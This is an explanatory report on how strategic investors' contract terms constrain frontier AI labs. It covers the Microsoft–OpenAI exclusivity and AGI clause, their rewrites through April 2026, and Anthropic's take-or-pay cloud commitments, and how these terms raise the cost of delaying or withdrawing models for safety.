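# How strategic investors' co-development rights constrain frontier AI labs

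## What does a strategic investor in an AI lab get besides shares?

A strategic investor is a company that buys a stake in another company partly to gain supplies, customers, technology or distribution, as well as a financial return. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise much of their money this way. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019. Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic, the maker of Claude, by the end of 2023. In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia committed $10 billion (Nolan 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Amazon also bought into OpenAI in February 2026.

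Strategic investors typically get more than shares. Their contracts can give them rights over decisions a lab would otherwise make alone, such as which cloud service may sell a new model and when. This matters for safety because labs test their models before release and sometimes find reasons to delay, restrict or withdraw them. A lab that has already promised a model to a partner has to weigh that promise against those reasons.

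### Why the sellers of computing power are also the investors

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which process trillions of words and adjust the billions or trillions of numbers (the "weights") that determine the model's outputs. Answering users afterwards, called inference, takes additional chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, cites his remark and quotes a cloud company's view that the quality of a trained model depends mostly on how much computing power goes into it.

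Spending has grown since then. Anthropic promised Amazon's cloud business, AWS, more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, when it was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the money Anthropic had raised at $141 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

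Only a few companies can sell computing on that scale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds, meaning data centres whose machines other firms rent. Each also designs AI chips, and at the time of the FTC staff report, customers could use those chips only by renting them from their designer. In 2023 chips were so scarce that some developers waited months for access.

Cloud companies that invest in AI labs get part of the money back as cloud revenue, a pattern the FTC staff called circular spending. Press reports put Google's early investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion and Anthropic's promised spending on Google's cloud at $3 billion or more. One cloud company put a large cloud commitment first on its list of reasons for a partnership. In another internal document, a cloud company noted that if the lab could not pay, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. The cloud companies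 also build their own models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another looked forward to a "crystal ball" showing what AI data centres would need in later years.

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Chip suppliers also help finance Anthropic. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix took part in a funding round, according to an announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of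 rent on its equipment, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### The rights

Deals differ, and no investor is known to hold everything on this list.

- **Equity, with or without votes.** A share is a claim on the lab's value, and it may or may not carry a vote. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company sets out Class A and Class N shares that differ only in voting and conversion. Class N has no ordinary vote, and its holders are mainly "strategic business partners".
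- **Spending commitments.** The lab promises to buy from its investor. When Amazon invested in OpenAI, the lab expanded an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, according to Amazon.
- **IP licences.** The investor may use the lab's models, code or research for a stated period and purpose. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, remarked in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".
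- **Exclusivity.** Only one partner may sell, host or license a given product. AWS is the only outside cloud that may distribute Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents, as OpenAI (2026) announced.
- **Rights of first refusal.** The investor may match an offer before the lab accepts it from someone else. Microsoft held such a right over OpenAI's new computing capacity from January to October 2025.
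- **Co-development.** The lab builds something jointly with the investor, or for it. OpenAI and AWS agreed to create a "Stateful Runtime Environment" together, which AWS customers will use to build AI applications and agents.
- **Early or customised access.** The investor gets a model sooner than others do, or in a version made for it. OpenAI also agreed to develop customised models with Amazon for Amazon's customer-facing applications.
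- **Information and consultation.** The lab shares figures, gives notice of decisions or asks for advice. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends from its partner lab, the FTC staff found.
- **Board seats and observers.** A director votes on the company's decisions, while a board observer attends meetings without a vote. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI until July 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

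An investor can also pay in stages. Nolan reported that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, and that $30 billion of it depends on milestones.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

Press releases mention the rights that both companies want to advertise, but FTC staff learned more because they could demand documents. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent these orders to Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied material through September 2024. The study covered the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. The orders asked for the agreements, internal analyses of each deal, and evidence of the investor's influence over matters such as launching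 or discontinuing products, pricing, granting access and hiring.

Staff sorted the terms into five groups:

1. equity and shares of revenue, with full acquisition left open as a possibility;
2. consultation, control and exclusivity rights, in varying degrees;
3. commitments to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud;
4. exchanges of resources and information, including discounted computing, intellectual property, engineers and training data;
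5. the chance to expand products, for instance by building the lab's models into the investor's software.

What the industry calls parity bears most directly on release decisions. Under at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those it sold directly. It could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or use substantially better models to attract customers to its own service. One cloud company wrote that its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the other seller, and that it had also sought equal features, pricing, pay for salespeople and marketing.

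Knowledge also moved between the companies. At least one deal placed employees of one partner in the other's teams, and a respondent called these people "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In another internal document, a respondent worried about cloud partners "cloning" a lab's research.

This evidence has considerable limits. To protect trade secrets, staff mostly referred to "at least one partnership", so a reader cannot tell whether the parity term bound OpenAI or Anthropic. The documents end in September 2024, before the far larger contracts of 2026. Staff also cautioned that companies had used their consultation rights to differing extents, and reached no conclusion on whether any deal broke the law or harmed competition.

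### Deployment autonomy and governance autonomy

One freedom a lab can lose in these deals is *deployment autonomy*, the ability to decide what to release, when, to whom and on what terms. A parity term limits the timing of releases, an exclusive distribution deal limits who may sell the product, and a promise of a customised model commits the lab to building one. A licence may matter most when the lab wants to withdraw a model, since the investor might be able to keep using it, depending on the licence's terms.

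*Governance autonomy* is a lab's freedom to choose who makes its decisions and what purpose guides them. Votes and board seats affect it directly, and so can conditions on funding. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter governing the second, $35 billion part of its OpenAI investment, does not require Amazon to buy the remaining shares while OpenAI is party to a definitive agreement to sell the company. OpenAI's directors can still legally sign such an agreement, but OpenAI could lose the money if they do.

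A lab may keep control of its governance and still give up some control over its commercial decisions. Amazon and Google, for example, have no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but a commercial contract could still fix when they receive its models.

### Gaps in the contract, and who fills them

No contract covers every event. A lab and its investor can agree on the date by which a model must be available on the investor's cloud, but they can hardly list in advance every danger a test might reveal and what each side must then do. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics largely for showing why it matters who has the right to decide what an incomplete contract leaves open.

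Gaps in a contract do more harm once one side has made an investment that it cannot easily move. Suppose a bakery spends $50,000 refitting its ovens for one mill's unusual flour, under a contract that fixes the price for a year. When the year ends, the mill asks for $10,000 a year more. The bakery would have refused that price at the start, when it could have picked another mill for nothing. Now leaving means paying for a second refit, so it pays the mill. Economists call this pressure hold-up. The mill could also use it to ask for something other than money, such as an end to a loaf that competes with the mill's own. A bakery that expects this may insist on a longer contract or never refit the ovens.

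Labs make investments of this kind when they adapt their software to an investor's machines. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and the FTC staff found signs in its public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon's software for programming its AI chips worked only with those chips. But a lab can spread the risk across suppliers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as "a single, fungible pool", according to its prospectus (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). A lab can also hold up a cloud company that builds a data centre around it, because the company needs the lab to keep paying. The cloud company that expected to resell its capacity evidently thought this risk was small.

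Hold-up is one reason to separate formal from real control, a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997. Formal control is the legal right to decide, while real control is the practical power to determine the decision. If a lab's board has full authority over a release but drops its plan because the lab's main supplier would object, the supplier has real control of that decision even though no contract clause grants it. Real control is much harder to observe than formal control, which is recorded in charters and share registers, because a supplier doesn't need to voice an objection that everyone can predict.

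### What outsiders cannot read

US securities rules let a company redact parts of a contract that it treats as private or confidential and considers not material to investors. Anthropic used this rule extensively when it filed its contracts in October 2026. Rijo found that the company had withheld the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity units tied to Amazon's, and the price of chips.

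The letter agreement between OpenAI and Amazon is also redacted, at more important points. Two of the conditions for the $35 billion, headed "Specified Event(s)" and "Commercial Agreements", are redacted in full. GeekWire noted that the companies also redacted the definition of the event that would force Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of these terms depends on a product launch. Similarly, FTC staff wrote that one partnership gave the cloud company input on something, but the public version of their report redacts what it was.

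Comparing a lab's filings with its partners' filings is of limited help. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen ties, only four of which both sides named. Alphabet referred to its counterparty as "a private company". The prospectus sections on major holders and related parties are based on voting shares, so they left out Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes. The two sides can also publish different figures for the same item. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September 2026, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

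The evidence for claims about these deals varies a lot in strength. Some terms are public and can be checked word for word, while others are known only through reporters' unnamed sources or inferred from what a lab did when its interests diverged from its investor's.

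## How did Microsoft's rights constrain OpenAI, and why were they rewritten?

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the longest-running of these deals, and an unusual amount of it is public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued both companies over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit business, and his lawsuit put early contract terms and internal emails into the court record. The companies also published summaries of the later versions.

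Before 2025, OpenAI could buy new cloud computing only from Microsoft. It could sell its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. It also needed Microsoft's approval to change its corporate structure. The companies loosened the contract three times between January 2025 and April 2026, as OpenAI sought deals first with Oracle and other data-centre partners, then with investors led by SoftBank, and then with Amazon. Microsoft gave up most of its exclusivity in return for a licence that OpenAI can apparently no longer end early by declaring that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most work.

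| | Before 2025 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft only | Microsoft may match rival offers | Any supplier | Any supplier |
| Selling the API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, excludes AGI | Unchanged | Exclusive until AGI; models and products to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
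| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | A reported 20% | Through 2030 | Until experts verify AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

### The investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In exchange it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and received a commercial licence to its technology, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. OpenAI explained in a 2019 announcement that it needed a lot of money for computing, and that building its own product would have changed its focus, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

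Microsoft also gained a say in how OpenAI governed itself. OpenAI had just placed a for-profit partnership beneath its nonprofit, with a limit on how much investors could earn. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions" needed the investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of investors' votes, weighted by how much money each had put in. Microsoft had put in 85%, so it could block any of these decisions, even though it had no seat on OpenAI's board.

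The contract left OpenAI more freedom over its products. When Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, Musk complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied privately that Microsoft had received a copy for its own products but that OpenAI would "retain autonomy to release our work ourselves", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman was answering a critic and had reason to play the licence down, but Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the same account in court in May 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). "Exclusive" evidently meant that OpenAI could not license the model to a third company but could still sell its own models.

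The second investment, of up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021, but neither company disclosed it until January 2023. Altman had told Microsoft's negotiators that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" to make them commercially successful. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's partnerships at the time, testified that before the third investment Altman told her it was important to reach $100 million of revenue in 2022 to keep Microsoft investing. There is no sign that this target was ever a contract term, but OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

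Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023. Across the three deals it had won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees. FTC staff had found employees moving between partners in at least one deal, which they did not name, and Nadella's testimony shows that Microsoft held such a right. Microsoft could also take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI sold its technology. That sounds closer to product decisions than the 2019 list of mergers and restructurings. The reported testimony doesn't make clear which decisions counted, or whether Microsoft could do more than give its views.

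Nadella said Microsoft wanted such extensive rights because it had made itself dependent on OpenAI. It could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He called this a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. In April 2022 he had written to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to the early PC business, in which Microsoft outgrew IBM after supplying its software. Each company therefore had reason to fear hold-up by the other. Microsoft could exploit its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI, but OpenAI could also have left with the technology that Microsoft had paid for. The licence and the embedded staff protected Microsoft against that.

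Microsoft had also collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship by the time of the trial, according to testimony reported by Quartz (2026). A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion invested.

### How the AGI clause worked

Under the 2019 contract, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the 36-page agreement, which became a trial exhibit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording is nearly identical to OpenAI's charter. Nadella confirmed in court that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI.

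OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025). If its board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to later models. Accounts differ on whether it would also have lost the older ones. GeekWire reported that Microsoft would have been cut off from future models, whereas Willison reads the terms as voiding all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The difference is considerable for Microsoft because its assistant Copilot was built on OpenAI's models. Under GeekWire's version, Copilot could have kept using the existing ones.

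Microsoft had little protection against an early declaration of AGI, since the meaning of "most economically valuable work" is open to dispute. The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported this in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes a summary of the report. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit test supplemented the original definition.

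Suppose OpenAI had built a system in 2024 that did most office work better than people but cost too much to run to ever earn large profits. Under the 2019 definition, the board could have declared AGI and ended Microsoft's access to whatever came next, but under the profit test it could not have. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected its first annual profit in 2029.

Under the reported test, OpenAI needed only the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, so it could have declared AGI before earning them, but the declaration would have rested on a forecast that Microsoft could dispute. The threshold also depended on OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, described in 2019 as larger than 90% of public companies. The January 2023 memo also mentioned a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double Microsoft's return in four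 years. If this increase applied to the cap, and the AGI test followed the cap, the bar for declaring AGI would have risen by 20% a year.

### January 2025: from exclusive supplier to right of first refusal

OpenAI's need for computing outgrew what one supplier would provide. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and other partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that the old contract would have blocked. Microsoft (2025) announced the same day that it had replaced its exclusivity over OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal. It also wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI building additional capacity, mainly for research and training, which implies that OpenAI had until then needed its investor's permission to build.

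A right of first refusal is less restrictive than exclusivity, because OpenAI gets its computing capacity whether or not Microsoft matches a rival's offer. The right can still discourage other bidders, who may prepare an offer only for Microsoft to match it and win the contract.

The rest of the contract stayed in place through 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure technology in its own products, the API remained exclusive to Azure, and the two companies continued to share revenue in both directions. OpenAI could now train a model in someone else's data centre, but it still had to sell API access to developers through Azure. It used its new freedom in the summer of 2025, when it agreed to run some of its services on Google's cloud (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft presumably declined to match that offer.

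### October 2025: what Microsoft got for its consent

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deal, testified that the conversion fell under Microsoft's 2019 approval rights. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year, so Microsoft could have cost OpenAI the money by withholding consent. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum on 11 September and the full agreement on 28 October.

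Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, uncapped returns, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It gave up its right of first refusal. Six days later OpenAI signed its first large contract with Amazon's cloud, which suggests that the right had been a real obstacle.

The new agreement also changed the AGI clause by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The published terms did not give the panel power to declare AGI itself, so OpenAI still chose when to raise the question. The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members.

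A declaration of AGI would also have mattered less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue share would end. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though those rights were due to expire in 2030 anyway.

Several of the October terms directly affect what OpenAI may release and to whom. The most important gives Microsoft access to post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI's summary includes no further detail on this. The phrase could mean that Microsoft must put safeguards around such a model when using it, or that OpenAI may withhold the model until safeguards exist. Under the second reading, OpenAI could refuse to hand over a model it considered dangerous, but only if OpenAI decides what "appropriate"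 means, and the companies did not say who decides.

Microsoft's research rights also cover models that OpenAI never releases, including those "intended for internal deployment or research only". If OpenAI judged a model too dangerous to sell and kept it for internal use, Microsoft would still have research rights to it until 2030 or AGI. Microsoft may not have a copy, however, because the published summary omits when, or whether, OpenAI must deliver such a model.

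OpenAI may also release open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, as long as they "meet requisite capability criteria". OpenAI wrote that it was "now able" to do this, which implies that the earlier contract had limited it. The companies did not publish the criteria or say whether they set a minimum or a maximum capability. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want a limit, because customers can run an open-weight model on any cloud without paying Microsoft. A maximum, unlike a minimum, would also serve safety, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

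OpenAI could now develop "some products" jointly with third parties, but it did not specify which ones. Any resulting API products had to run exclusively on Azure, while other products could run on any cloud. The only exception to the API rule was for US national security customers, whom OpenAI could now serve on whichever cloud they used.

The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the old contract had restricted this. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI kept its consumer hardware out of the licence.

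### Did the AGI clause protect OpenAI's mission?

The clause arguably served OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders, and a licence without an exception would have given Microsoft rights to the technology the nonprofit cared about most. The exception left the decision to a board whose legal duties, according to OpenAI's 2018 term sheet for investors, were only to the nonprofit. In May 2023 Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", and the clause was the main contractual safeguard against that.

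Others saw the AGI clause as a bargaining chip. During the tense negotiations of mid-2025, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, according to press reports summarised in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*. Windows Central mentioned claims that OpenAI had considered declaring it early, by shipping a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, so that it could leave Microsoft. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. Publicly, Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in February 2025, and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder pointed out. OpenAI had written in March that it no longer saw AGI as a single moment, which fits badly with a contract that ends when AGI is declared.

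The two explanations are compatible, since a right to cut off an investor is valuable in negotiations because the holder might use it. A better test is what OpenAI accepted in exchange for the right. In October 2025 OpenAI let Microsoft keep its access to post-AGI models in return for consent to its new structure and the freedom to buy computing anywhere. In April 2026 it gave up the rest of the clause and could then sell on every cloud. Both times OpenAI traded a limit on Microsoft's access to its most advanced technology for commercial freedom. The only published safety condition that replaced the limit was the phrase about guardrails.

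The reported profit test supports the same conclusion. Under it, the clause would have taken effect only once the technology could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were due. A clause designed to keep dangerous or transformative technology out of commercial hands would instead depend on how capable the technology was.

Even on the more generous reading, the clause was a weak safeguard. It restricted Microsoft's use of AGI but not OpenAI's. Until 2025, OpenAI's board would also have needed Microsoft's data centres to run the model after declaring AGI, so although it formally controlled the declaration, it probably had much less control in practice. The clause most likely began as a sincere protection for the mission, but by 2025 it served mainly as leverage.

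### February 2026: Amazon's deal and the Azure exclusivity

The remaining exclusivity became a problem when Amazon invested in OpenAI in February 2026. Under the October terms, an API product that OpenAI developed with a third party had to run on Azure. The Stateful Runtime Environment that OpenAI had agreed to build with Amazon looked a lot like an API product, since developers would use it to build applications on OpenAI's models.

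On the day of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI published a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) in which they insisted that nothing in the October agreement had changed and that it had always allowed for collaborations like Amazon's. They wrote that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs.

A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's software has to resend the whole conversation with each new question. A stateful service stores the conversation, files and progress, which is useful for an agent that works on a task for hours. OpenAI's October summary mentions only "Azure API exclusivity" and does not use the word "stateless". Either the contract always made this distinction, or the companies later agreed on a narrower reading that allowed a deal with Amazon.

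Microsoft would still benefit considerably under this reading. If a bank bought the new environment from Amazon, the environment could store the bank's files and the agent's progress on Amazon's cloud, but any stateless call the agent made to an OpenAI model would run on Azure. Frontier, the agent platform that Amazon was to distribute, would also stay on Azure, so Amazon would be selling a product hosted by its main rival. The companies also stated that their revenue-sharing arrangement had always included OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds, so Microsoft would collect a share of the revenue.

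Despite the friendly statement, there was a dispute, though it is hard to judge how serious it was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, The Information reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud would break the Azure contract, and that this set off the next renegotiation. Altman and Nadella reportedly settled the terms personally. Foley wrote that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. No court or arbitrator ruled on whether a stateful environment counted as an API product.

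### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

The companies announced the amendment on 27 April 2026, the morning jury selection began in Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was an issue in the case. GeekWire called the timing notable, though neither company mentioned the trial. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft again published identical terms.

OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said OpenAI's models would appear within weeks on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI may license the same technology to others.

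Revenue-share payments now go only from OpenAI to Microsoft. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, which The Information reported as 20%. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) put at 20%. Total payments are now capped, at $38 billion according to The Information. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue.

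OpenAI owes these payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither company mentioned AGI in the announcement, but Willison, Foley and Ars Technica all took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone. They are right about money and exclusivity, because the payments no longer depend on AGI and there is no exclusivity left for AGI to end. It is less clear that the clause is gone for Microsoft's rights to research methods, which under the October terms were to expire at AGI or in 2030. The April terms cover only "models and products", so the panel could conceivably still have to decide whether AGI has been reached for the purpose of those rights.

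Microsoft also had reasons to agree. OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion, and some investors were already worried about whether OpenAI could pay. OpenAI is more likely to earn the money it owes if it can sell on every cloud. Two of Foley's colleagues at Directions on Microsoft, which advises Microsoft's customers, suggested other motives. Wes Miller thought the change might distract regulators concerned about lock-in, and David Berry noted that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic. These are outside analysts' opinions, but it seems clear that by 2026 OpenAI's growth mattered more to Microsoft than exclusivity did.

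### What OpenAI still cannot do alone

OpenAI's products must still "ship first on Azure" unless they need capabilities Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support". Read literally, the "and" means OpenAI could not launch elsewhere first merely because Microsoft had declined to support a product it was able to support. The companies probably meant "or", which is how GeekWire and Foley both paraphrased the exception. They did not say how long Azure's head start lasts.

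This term restricts where OpenAI can release a model first, but OpenAI can still delay a release for as long as it likes. The term may matter more in a limited release. If OpenAI wanted to give a risky model to a few security researchers through another cloud before anyone else had it, it would have to show that this did not count as "shipping" a product, or go through Azure first.

OpenAI also cannot end Microsoft's licence before 2032. If OpenAI discovered that a model was dangerous, it could immediately stop offering it through its own service. Microsoft's licence to the model would continue, however, and nothing in the published terms obliges Microsoft to stop using it. Microsoft might well stop anyway to protect its customers and reputation.

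The revenue share and the Azure commitment don't depend on any particular model, but they do mean OpenAI has to keep earning. The October 2025 commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services is the larger obligation, and the April announcement did not change it.

Several older terms went unmentioned in April, so outsiders cannot tell whether they still apply. They include Microsoft's right to place employees inside OpenAI, the "safety guardrails" attached to post-AGI models, Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI builds only for internal use, and the criteria that OpenAI may still have to meet before it can publish a model's weights.

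## How do compute-for-equity deals raise the cost of slowing down?

OpenAI still has to buy the $250 billion of Azure services it promised, even though Microsoft's exclusivity has ended, and Anthropic has made several similar commitments. Anthropic sells Claude through all three large clouds, so no single partner decides where its models appear. But it must pay those clouds for years whether or not it uses their computers.

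In a compute-for-equity deal, a company invests in a lab, and the lab promises to buy computing capacity from that company or its affiliates. Anthropic's commitments to its three cloud investors are take-or-pay, meaning it owes minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. If Anthropic stopped selling a model for safety reasons, it would lose that model's revenue and still owe the minimum.

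If Anthropic withdrew for three months a model that earned 40% of its revenue, the pause would cost about $6.8 billion under its present take-or-pay contracts, based on late-2026 figures. It would cost roughly half that if Anthropic paid only for the computing it used. Anthropic could afford either sum, since it had about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after its stock market listing in November 2026. A slowdown lasting years would be much harder to pay for.

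### The minimum payments

Anthropic disclosed the main terms in its IPO prospectus, which it filed in October 2026 and amended several times before the shares began trading on 19 November. The newsletter articles *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describe the terms in most detail. The table uses the amended filing of 2 November. Its last column spreads each total evenly over the contract, except for SpaceXAI, where it gives the full rate that Anthropic expected to reach in December 2026.

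| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Grounds for leaving | Cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's serious, unremedied breach | $4.1 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's serious, unremedied breach | $2.8 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it has not delivered | $1.7 billion |
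| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, after an initial period | $9.3 billion |

The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or about $8.6 billion a quarter. The Google and Amazon deals also include a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If the minimum for some period were $4 billion and Anthropic used $3 billion of computing, it would pay another $1 billion and get nothing for it.

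A three-month dip would cost Anthropic money at once if the companies compared spending with the minimum every quarter, but if they did so once a year or over the whole contract, Anthropic could make up the shortfall later by using more. The true-ups are also subject to adjustments and exceptions, which might reduce the cost of a dip.

Using less capacity than expected doesn't release Anthropic from any of the three contracts. Neither Zinner nor Sean lists a safety problem with a model among the grounds for ending the contracts. Microsoft's contract is slightly looser, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. That could matter, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned.

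Cloud companies have a good reason to insist on minimum purchases, because a take-or-pay contract stops a lab from demanding better terms after the cloud company has built a data centre for it. The contract also shifts the risk of weak demand to the lab, including weak demand caused by a safety pause.

The commitments were still growing as Anthropic prepared to list. The Google minimum was about $114.5 billion in Anthropic's first filing, on 26 October, and $121.3 billion a week later. The Microsoft minimum had reached $47.2 billion by the final prospectus, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article about who bought shares in the listing. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity on Google's AI chips (TPUs) for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, an estimate it leaves out of its table of commitments.

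Sean counted $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments in the amended filing. That figure overstates what Anthropic must pay, because it mixes firm minimums with contracts that either side can cancel. A more useful number is the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owed in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, or about $17.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. If revenue stopped growing, these bills alone would use up all of it.

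*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had firmly committed to about $10.8 billion in future spending, while Anthropic had promised at least $475 billion to cloud suppliers. The company has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. It told investors in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to fall.

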